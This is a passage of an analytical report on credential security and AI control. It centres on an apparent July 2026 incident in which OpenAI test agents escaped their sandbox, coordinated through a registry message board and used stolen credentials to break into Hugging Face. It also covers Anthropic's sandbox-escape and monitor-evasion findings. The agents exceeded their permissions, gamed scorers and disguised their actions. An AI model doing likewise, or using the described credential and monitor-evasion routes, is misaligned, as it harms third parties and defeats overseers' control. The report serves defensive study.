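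Both sides have a point, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose a lab has 200 credentials. If they are scattered and each has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, the lab can expect to lose ten that year. If they are all in one secrets manager, and there is a 1% chance that somebody empties it, the expected loss is two. The secrets manager is five times better on average, but if somebody does empty it, the lab loses all 200 credentials at once, whereas scattered credentials leak a few at a time.

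For ordinary business purposes, the option with the lower average is usually better, especially since the lab can replace all 200 credentials quickly. For AI control, the bad year matters more, because an agent with every credential also has those of the monitors and the shutdown tools. The best argument for central systems is that they make it easy to respond, but that is true only if someone can still see what is happening and has the power to act.

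The best arrangement is probably to have two central secrets managers, one for the agents and the systems they work on, and another for the monitors, log stores and shutdown tools. No identity in the first has any permission in the second, so the monitors keep working even if an agent takes over the first. The lab also keeps most of the benefits of fast credential replacement and good logging. Two secrets managers cost more to run, and they slightly complicate emergencies because responders need to log in to both.

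The two are most likely to become connected again through the people who administer them. If the same engineers manage both from the same laptops, through the same single sign-on, an intruder like the one at CircleCI could reach both, and so could an agent running under one of those engineers' accounts. CircleCI responded by reducing the number of staff with access to live systems and requiring a further identity check from those who kept it, even if they already had a valid session. A lab could go further and give the second secrets manager its own logins, with administrators who do not run agents on the machines they use for that work.

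CircleCI also recommends storing fewer secrets. Instead of keeping a customer's cloud key, a pipeline can present a short-lived token that proves its identity to the customer's cloud provider, which then decides what to allow. An intruder who copied CircleCI's database would find no long-lived cloud key in it. One system still signs all of these tokens, though, so the monitors' identity tokens need to come from a different signing system.

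A lab can test whether its oversight tools' credentials are separate from its agents' by suspending the agents' secrets manager and login system for longer than any token they issue stays valid. If the monitors stop receiving events or the shutdown tool stops working, they depend on the agents' systems. An administrator could still have accounts on both sides, so the lab also has to check the two access lists for people and programs that appear on both.

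## Credentials in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. The agents discovered several new software flaws, but much of what they did was finding and using credentials. Some belonged to OpenAI, some to Hugging Face, and some to uninvolved members of the public.

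### The evaluation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it made safety depend heavily on the sandbox. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use but with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

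The tasks included 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents collected credentials to help them pass a test.

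### One registry credential for many workloads

OpenAI had given its research agents a shared credential for Artifactory, the internal registry they downloaded software packages from. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the registry asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own, and they gradually came to use the registry as a message board. They did this with the credential they had been given and didn't exploit any flaw.

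The containment premise was literally true of these notes, since the agents used a system that OpenAI had given them access to. But the system also connected the agents to one another, which OpenAI had not intended. A control argument that treated each agent as isolated would therefore have been wrong, even though no agent had exceeded its permissions.

A narrower credential might not have stopped the agents from communicating. OpenAI removed the shared credential when it rebuilt the registry in early July, but agents started a new message board on July 8. Wijk and colleagues found that using this board required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, because Artifactory is not designed to hide users' activity from one another. Least privilege limits what each agent may do with a shared service, but agents can still communicate if they can see traces of one another's permitted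 actions.

The shared credential also made it harder to tell which agent did what. Many agents on the July board chose names for themselves, which helped investigators follow the conversation. A lab shouldn't rely on these names, because an agent that wanted to hide could use another agent's name or none.

On June 26, agents combined the shared credential with a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator's token at 20:15 UTC. Within 22 minutes they had created two new accounts with administrator rights. OpenAI does not give a lifetime for the shared credential or the administrator's token, but the new accounts would have outlived the token in any case.

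The agents kept this access for about nine days. An alert on June 27 had led responders to the evaluation, but they let it continue. Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use made the registry unavailable, and the staff who came to repair it found the unauthorized access. OpenAI then took the registry offline and revoked the agents' credentials. This is worrying for the revocation premise because OpenAI acted only after the agents had accidentally broken the service they were using. Agents that used the registry less heavily might have kept their access for longer.

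### Other people's tokens

The rebuilt registry came online early on July 6, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8. They later used other unknown flaws in the registry to reach outside services on a large scale. On July 9 the registry also issued them anonymous access tokens valid for one year. The agents failed to use them to gain administrator access, so the tokens' scope was apparently narrow enough, but it is hard to see why an anonymous user of a research registry would need a token for a year.

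OpenAI believed it was testing separate agents in closed containers. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they achieved things they could not have achieved alone. The internal research model had also been in training while the registry offered an unintended message board and internet access. These runs fail the fidelity premise because their results would describe a different environment from the one OpenAI had in mind.

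Once the agents had internet access, they could use credentials that strangers had leaked. On July 9 they found a login for a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, in a public archive of pasted text. They were using the account 45 minutes later and kept files there, including more credentials, until July 13. They also took over a testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network.

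The most important find came on July 10, when an agent discovered 14 Hugging Face user tokens in one of the platform's public datasets. The agent confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform, then posted the tokens on the message board, where any other agent could get them. OpenAI does not report how old the tokens were or when they were due to expire. Such a discovery was fairly likely, since Truffle Security had found more than 220,000 working credentials in the platform's public datasets.

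OpenAI could not have prevented this by managing its own credentials better, because it had not issued the tokens and could not revoke them. A lab can search its own machines for saved keys, but not the whole internet. An agent with unrestricted internet access can reach every system for which somebody has published a working credential. For these credentials, the containment premise depends on network restrictions, which had already failed.

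The tokens also made it harder for Hugging Face to tell who had uploaded something, because an upload made with a token would appear to come from the token's owner. Drift's customers had a similar problem when an intruder's requests appeared under the integration's name. The agents had done something similar on a smaller scale on May 26, when they used exposed tokens to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion.

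### Inside Hugging Face's production systems

On July 11 at 04:38 UTC, agents exploited a weakness in how Hugging Face processed datasets. The exploit caused a worker, one of the programs that do this processing, to disclose secrets from its environment. The secrets were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. Hugging Face had already lost production credentials when agents first ran a command on one of its machines at 16:07, eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure.

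Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on July 27, 2026. The table combines OpenAI's report with later summaries of that timeline.

| Credential | Who or what held it | Lifetime | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database credential | A dataset worker | Static | Read an internal database |
| Machine's role credentials | The machine running the worker | Temporary, but available again on request | Identified themselves as the machine and requested other tokens |
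| VPN key | Automated testing systems | Long-lived and reusable | Added machines to the company's private network 181 times |
| Connector credential | A tool for managing access to clusters | Unclear | Listed about 54 cluster destinations and gained administrator rights |
| Token-signing key | Production services | Unclear | Made a token that opened a user's private files |
| Code repository key | A GitHub integration | Unclear | Copied private code and proposed a change to it |

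Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the database credential was static and stored in the worker's environment. Storing a credential there is convenient because a program can read it at startup, but anyone who can make the program reveal its settings also gets the credential. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT services firm noze, reports that the agents read the database without changing it and that network records rule out a bulk copy.

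The temporary credentials came from the metadata service, as in the Capital One breach. Elastic, a security software company, reports that the agents had first tried to reach the service from outside, through the dataset system. That failed because Hugging Face allowed the system to fetch data only from approved addresses. Once agents were running code on a worker, they could query the metadata service directly. One agent was refused when it tried to use the credentials to read the cluster's secrets, but another used the machine's identity to get new tokens for other services. According to noze, Hugging Face did not block containers across the cluster from reaching the metadata service until after the incident.

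At 20:23, a little over four hours after their first command, the agents read a secret store that held 136 production keys, including the VPN key. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, found no flaw in its product, since the agents had presented a valid key. Hugging Face used the key to add temporary testing machines to its network, so it had to work without a person present, but it did not need to be reusable for days. A single-use key would have allowed the agents at most one enrolment instead of 181. Each enrolment also appeared as a new machine with a new name, which made it harder to see that they all used the same stolen key.

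The connector credential widened the agents' access the most. They obtained it late on July 11 from a tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to its Kubernetes clusters. Several systems shared the connector, and a provisioning error had given its account full administrator rights, according to noze. OpenAI reports that an agent used it around midnight to list about 54 destinations. The agent also gained the equivalent of an administrator's view of one cluster, and within hours agents had created containers with high privileges in other clusters. A container with unrestricted access to its machine can read the data in other containers on that machine. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters.

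Containment failed because access was scoped too broadly. As in the six-system example in the previous section, reviewing the worker's own permissions would not have shown that the worker could be used to reach a connector with administrator rights.

Revoking individual tokens would have achieved little, as with Microsoft's signing key in 2023. The agents used a token made with Hugging Face's key to download a user's private 731-megabyte file, which contained material for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark.

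### How far it went

Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed code on a separate branch of one repository and opened a draft proposal, but nobody merged or released the changes. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the attack, contains 17,613 recovered actions over four and a half days. According to noze, 7,677 of them took place on July 11.

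Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which contained solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges. It found no access to other customer content and no tampering with its public models or datasets. The damage was limited more by what the agents were looking for than by what their credentials allowed. They had keys to cloud accounts, company messages and source code, and mostly used them to look for material about a benchmark. A control argument has to account for what a hostile agent could have done with the same access.

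Hugging Face ended the intrusion on July 13. The last recorded action was at 14:14, after the security team had cut network access. By then the agents had held production credentials for more than 57 hours, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face then revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Several of the company's tools had produced warnings during the attack, but according to noze, nobody had connected them in time or raised their priority. This matters for the revocation premise because the slow step was recognizing what the separate warnings meant.

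### Hugging Face's diagnosis

Hugging Face said that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Agents can test more routes, replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret. The company did not conclude that it had faced an entirely new kind of attack.

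The weaknesses that noze picks out from the company's timeline are indeed ordinary:

- a shared connector whose account had administrator rights by mistake
- a signing key stored among secrets that a compromised program could read
- a working VPN key in a place where untrusted code could run.

The agents needed flaws in OpenAI's registry to reach the internet reliably and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing to get into one part of its systems. Credentials then took them to most of the other parts. Noze therefore goes too far in concluding that the defences broke "on identities, not on code". Willison draws the opposite lesson, that the best models without extra guardrails will find an exploit wherever there is one. The two views are fairly compatible, since each explains part of the intrusion. The distinction matters to labs in practice because they can list the keys they have issued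 but not the flaws that nobody has discovered.

Routine key replacement is also less useful against fast attackers. These agents went from the first leaked secret to cluster administrator access in roughly 20 hours, so replacing keys monthly or even weekly would probably have made no difference.

Tailscale asks why any program could read 136 long-lived keys at once, and suggests two alternatives. A vault can hold the long-lived secrets and issue only short-lived ones, or programs can send their requests through a proxy that adds the credential, so that they never see it. Tailscale sells such a proxy and believes it would have prevented the agents from reading the keys. That seems right, though agents controlling a worker could still have sent requests through the proxy with the worker's permissions. They would have lost that access when they lost the worker, whereas a copied key keeps working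 elsewhere.

### July 19 at OpenAI

Six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, agents gained wide access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI treats this activity separately and says it did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise, but a credential connects the two. On July 13, agents had stolen the key the rebuilt registry used to sign its administrator tokens. They left the key material, and code for making tokens with it, in a part of the registry that anyone could read without logging in.

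On July 19, agents from a different internal model found this material during a separate evaluation. The key still worked, so they made a new administrator's token, which the registry accepted, without any involvement from the agents that had stolen the key. Stopping an agent doesn't withdraw the access it has obtained if it has left a copy of the credential where another agent can find it. To satisfy the revocation premise, a lab has to replace every credential that a misbehaving agent could have read, including those it doesn't appear to have used. OpenAI could not do that because it had not yet discovered the theft.

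The agents got from the registry to a Kubernetes cluster and then to OpenAI's secrets manager. The times below are in UTC, and July 19 was a Sunday.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related calls by the registry's roles |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from the secrets manager |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs the registry |
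| 16:48 | An agent creates another administrator account on the registry |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 on July 20 | Responders delete that administrator account |

The alert fired two hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets, but responders only began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert, nearly three hours too late to protect the secrets. They may not have been slow by ordinary standards, since an alert about unusual calls takes investigation to understand and nobody had yet linked this one to Hugging Face. But if a lab needs five hours to understand an alert, it has to assume in its safety case that an agent can use its access for at least that long.

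The 956 secrets included the registry's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. These sensors are programs that collect evidence from individual machines. OpenAI does not say what these credentials permitted or report that the agents used them against the sensors. But the independence premise had failed by 14:43, whatever the agents did next. The successful alert is weak evidence that monitoring would survive such a failure, because the tool raised it before the agents had read the credentials.

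The agents also used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers (services that direct incoming traffic) in OpenAI's cloud account, which potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. Anyone with the right cloud credential can change a lab's network boundary, so the boundary may not protect the lab if credentials leak.

To withdraw access, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 registry folders that agents had used for messages. By July 23 OpenAI had shut down all the workloads it then knew of from the model family behind the attack, but on July 29 it found and stopped one more version of the model. A policy of withdrawing every copy of a model after an incident requires a complete list of the copies.

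### How the companies found the connection

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used or whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Neither company realised at the time that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

For a week after the attack ended, nobody could say whose agents had carried it out. Stolen credentials helped to settle the question. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had left in the Organization 1 account. They passed the credentials on to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response and had seen the address of OpenAI's registry in its investigation. The answer therefore depended partly on the agents' failure to remove those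 files. Not knowing whose agents carried out an attack is a more basic failure of attribution than not knowing which of several agents sent a request.

The agents also tried to make their records misleading. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent successfully disguised some of its actions, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if the investigators received a different kind of record from those logs. The disagreement matters because attribution and independence both require a log that the agent cannot alter, and a transcript that the agent helps to produce may not be one.

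### Who wrote the record

Nearly everything known about the credentials comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had an interest in showing that it understood the failure and had dealt with it, and Hugging Face had an interest in showing that the damage was small. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The two companies worked from separate logs, so it is reassuring that their accounts agree on the main sequence of events.

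The accounts agree less on details. OpenAI reports full control of at least one production machine at Hugging Face, while Intelliway and noze put the number at eleven, citing Hugging Face's timeline. According to that timeline, agents were running commands with full privileges in the Modal customer's application from 04:01 on July 9, more than seven hours before the first case OpenAI confirmed. Noze says Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes to its code, but OpenAI describes a modified repository and a branch that was later deleted. Hugging Face may have meant only changes that remained.

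The outside investigation was short and did not cover most of these questions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their formal scope began on June 26, but they concentrated on July 7 to 13, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as their whole assignment. The investigation excluded the events of July 19, so nobody outside OpenAI and its advisers has published a check of OpenAI's account of the 956 secrets.

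They studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, using about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. Because there was too much material to read, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth roughly $400,000. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims.

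Hugging Face's inventory of stolen credentials depends on how well it decoded the traffic. A simple search of its logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets it eventually found, according to noze, and Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct much of the rest. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack material. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials off other companies' servers.

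Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on September 25, describes more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that outside researchers had recovered from public web links, including Hugging Face keys. The company had not known about the links, though it said it already had the contents. The keys had been online for over two months, but Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked them all in July, so they no longer worked.

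## How often models use credentials they were not given

The agents that broke into Hugging Face readily collected credentials, but they were being tested without the usual safeguards. The risk from a forgotten key depends partly on how often agents use keys they were not given.

To help with its task, an agent might use a credential that someone left in view. It might search for credentials after something blocks its work, or use one after someone has explicitly told it not to. The first can happen when a well-meaning agent doesn't realise the credential is off limits. The last is much more worrying because it means that instructions don't reliably constrain the agent.

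There are clear examples of the first two. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 found credentials in its test environment within about 30 actions and used them to reach the internet. OpenAI reported that an agent in a May training run couldn't find a file through ordinary searches, so it tried a Hugging Face user's token that was already exposed online. Evidence on explicit prohibitions comes mostly from experiments.

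### Anthropic's weakened sandbox

Anthropic has tested several models in a sandbox that it deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

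Control evaluations measure what a model is capable of, but weakening the sandbox makes sense for measuring its inclination to escape. In a well-sealed sandbox, a model that tries to get out and fails may leave the same result as one that never tries.

The 3.1% covers files as well as credentials, so the rate for credentials alone could be lower. It also doesn't distinguish between keys left in view and keys the model was told not to touch. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is two scenarios in 1,000, which is too small to mean much. The large drop is from Mythos 5 to the two newer models.

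Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A separate set of audits looked for the same suspicion using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

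If the model suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, and never used outside credentials or files in those scenarios, its rate in the others would be 3.1% / 0.57, or about 5.4%. That is still far below 39%. This estimate is rough because the 43% comes from different transcripts, and suspicion may have been more common in the sandbox.

Suspicion of being tested could also raise the rate. A model that thinks someone is judging its conduct may be more careful, but one that thinks its surroundings are fake may decide that nothing it does can hurt anyone. Several Claude models reasoned in this second way while attacking real companies.

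### Four incidents on the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, which it groups into three incidents, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. In a later audit, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

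All four incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. The prompts also contained no limits on where the models could look.

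| Model | Credentials involved | What they opened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A security company's, leaked by its malware scanner | The company's live database | The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Application and infrastructure credentials of a company whose name resembled the fictional target's | Not stated; the model also reached a production database | In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account |
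| An internal research model | Tokens and passwords of an unrelated company, some from an exposed web page | The company's application | The model downloaded files and left a remote-control script, then stopped |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | A password in a file on a third party's machine | Administrator access to the system | The model collected more credentials and read one person's personal information |

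Anthropic does not report how long any of these credentials were valid. The open connection, not the credentials, caused the original exposure, but the credentials let the models go further once they were outside. Anthropic says the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them. One vendor had made the common mistake of letting its scanner hold credentials to a live database, even though the scanner's job was to run untrusted code.

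In three of the four incidents, the model began its search after something had blocked its task. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions without finding the hidden information. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its target and tried to quit the task, but the quit command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's setup. It tried to quit seven more times before the session ended.

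Giving a model a way to stop can make a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Such instructions are easy to add and would probably prevent some searches for credentials by agents that are only stuck.

### How the audit changed the diagnosis

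In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. The newest of the three stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic found encouraging.

In the audit, Anthropic replayed the research model from the moment it recognised the company. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so its stopping in the original run may have been partly luck.

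Anthropic also concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had seen during the incident, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1%. Anthropic now describes two alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

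An agent's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to what it will do with a key. An agent might reason that a credential must be part of its task because the task would be impossible without it.

The incidents also show that a rate depends heavily on which runs it counts. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, far below 3.1% or 39%. But most of the 141,006 runs may have given the model no reason to leave the exercise, whereas the weakened sandbox was designed to offer an opportunity.

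Low counts can also reflect poor detection. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. When Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact transcript monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

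### Whether prohibitions work

None of the four prompts included an instruction to stay off other systems. "You have no internet access" describes the environment, so a model that finds a working connection can conclude that the description was wrong. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

Anthropic tested instructions by inserting them into replays of the incidents. Mythos 5 never stopped when it had no reminder of which systems were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three.

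Opus 4.7 responded more strongly. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

These experiments measured attacks on outside systems, but the results probably apply to credentials too. They suggest that explicit prohibitions work well while they are recent and clear. That is a problem for long tasks, because an instruction given at the start does not stay recent, and the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely ran for roughly 1,300 to 2,100 actions. But Anthropic inserted the reminders when the models were already close to causing harm, and an instruction at the start might have kept them from getting that close.

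Another set of tests included the prohibition from the start. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

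### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI found that the setting a model runs in can matter as much as the model. After the July incident, it built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt instead of the lighter, more generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and a system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before any task.

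OpenAI's report refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to Codex, its coding agent, in another, but gives no absolute rates for either. A hundredfold reduction would leave one run in 200 if the model had compromised infrastructure in half of all runs under the research prompt, or one in 10,000 if it had done so in one run in 100. Compromising infrastructure is also a broader category than using a stray credential, so one rate could fall without the other falling.

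Still, a reduction of that size from changing the setup is good news for ordinary deployments. It helps less in a lab's research infrastructure, where agents often run without the production setup, as they did in July. A lab could use the production prompt in more of its research, but that would sometimes defeat the purpose of a capability test.

### From a rate to a number of incidents

If an agent uses an outside credential in a fraction p of its opportunities, and it has n opportunities, the expected number of uses is:

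p × n

At 3% per opportunity, 1,000 opportunities give about 30 uses. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one use is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This passes 50% after only 23 opportunities at a rate of 3%.

| Rate per opportunity | Expected uses in 1,000 opportunities | Chance of at least one use in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 390 | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 30 | 95% |
| 0.03% | 0.3 | 3% |

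The last row shows the effect of a hundredfold reduction from 3%. A lab that also gave its agents a hundred times as many opportunities would be back at 30 uses.

An opportunity is a situation like those in the test, where an outside credential is within reach and the model has some reason to use it. Most tasks probably don't present one. Suppose a lab runs a million agent tasks a month and 0.1% of them do. At a 3% rate of use, those 1,000 opportunities would lead to about 30 uses. If better credential hygiene removed half of the exposed credentials, and so half of the opportunities, the lab could expect about 15 uses from the same model. Training and instructions reduce the rate of use instead.

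The 3% figure cannot predict how many uses a particular lab will see, because Anthropic chose the test scenarios to reveal a behaviour and they are not a sample of real work. The calculation also gives every use the same weight, although 29 of 30 uses might open nothing important and one might open the secrets manager. Uses may not be independent either, because an agent that finds a key can pass it to others, as agents did in July.

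Figures from real use are hard to compare with test results. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that one class of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can contain hundreds. If a task had 200 completions and each carried an independent 0.01% risk, about 2% of tasks would include such an action. A rate of 0.01% per completion can therefore mean a risk per task fairly close to 3%.

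### Is training solving the problem?

There is a reasonable case that the rate is falling. In a weakened sandbox, it fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to about 3% for two later models. Anthropic also ran simulated software tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic suspects that much of the problem comes from flawed training tasks that reward cheating. To test this, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. If flawed tasks are the main cause, labs can reduce the problem by fixing them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month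 and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments.

But training can also make this behavior more common. OpenAI found that its research model increasingly probed infrastructure outside the task during one of its training runs, because doing so sometimes earned a reward.

Comparing newer models with Mythos 5 also makes them look better than comparing them with earlier models. In the capture-the-flag simulation, the newest models tested caused severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs, while the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in 21% and 22%. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models. Even so, part of the recent improvement may be due to Mythos 5 having been unusually bad.

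A test result of zero can also be misleading. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the simulated software tasks, but an outside partner saw it exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. In 150 runs, zero uses of a credential the model was not given would still be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

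The models discussed so far were, as far as anyone can tell, trying to complete their tasks. A control argument also has to cover a hostile model, which has a strong reason to behave well in tests. It could ignore hundreds of minor keys and wait for one that gives access to the monitoring system. If it acted on one opportunity in 10,000, a test with 150 runs would have about a 1.5% chance of catching it. This strategy requires the ability to take an action very rarely on purpose, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an evaluation of that ability.

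A lab can reply that it doesn't rely on control alone. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment that is unknown and present in all settings is very unlikely. It also makes the weaker claim that, if this is wrong, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Low rates of unauthorized credential use in tests can support the first claim, although the report lists undetected awareness of testing among its limitations. They don't support the second claim, which depends on credentials.

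The low rates are progress and should mean fewer accidents, but they belong in the part of a safety case that argues the model wouldn't try. In the part about control, a lab should assume that the agent will use any credential it can find if that would help it cause serious harm. High rates are relevant to both parts. A model that uses outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios is already testing the containment premise, whatever its goals are.

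## What published security frameworks commit labs to

Outsiders have to rely mostly on what a lab publishes to learn whether it has planned for agents that misuse credentials. The main documents are safety frameworks, in which labs describe how they will manage the most severe risks from their models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, these frameworks began as voluntary policies and later became a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

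The labs' own documents include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company meets its legal obligations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to security levels that RAND, a US research organisation, published in 2024. The important questions for AI control are whether a document contains specific rules about credentials, whether it treats the lab's own agents as a possible threat, and whether anyone outside the lab can check compliance.

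| Document | Rules about credentials | The lab's own agents as a threat | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels (2024) | Yes, to protect model weights | No, the attackers are people | None, since the levels are advice |
| Anthropic's scaling policy (July 2026) | None | Yes | Yearly check of procedures; review of risk reports in some cases |
| OpenAI's two frameworks | Multi-factor authentication and multi-party approval | In part | Security certifications and, separately, embedded assessors |
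| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | None of its own; relies on RAND's levels | Yes | No required audit |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (July 2025) | Yes, mostly for staff and model weights | Yes | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | None | Yes, through risks from internal use | Reports to the state, but no audit |

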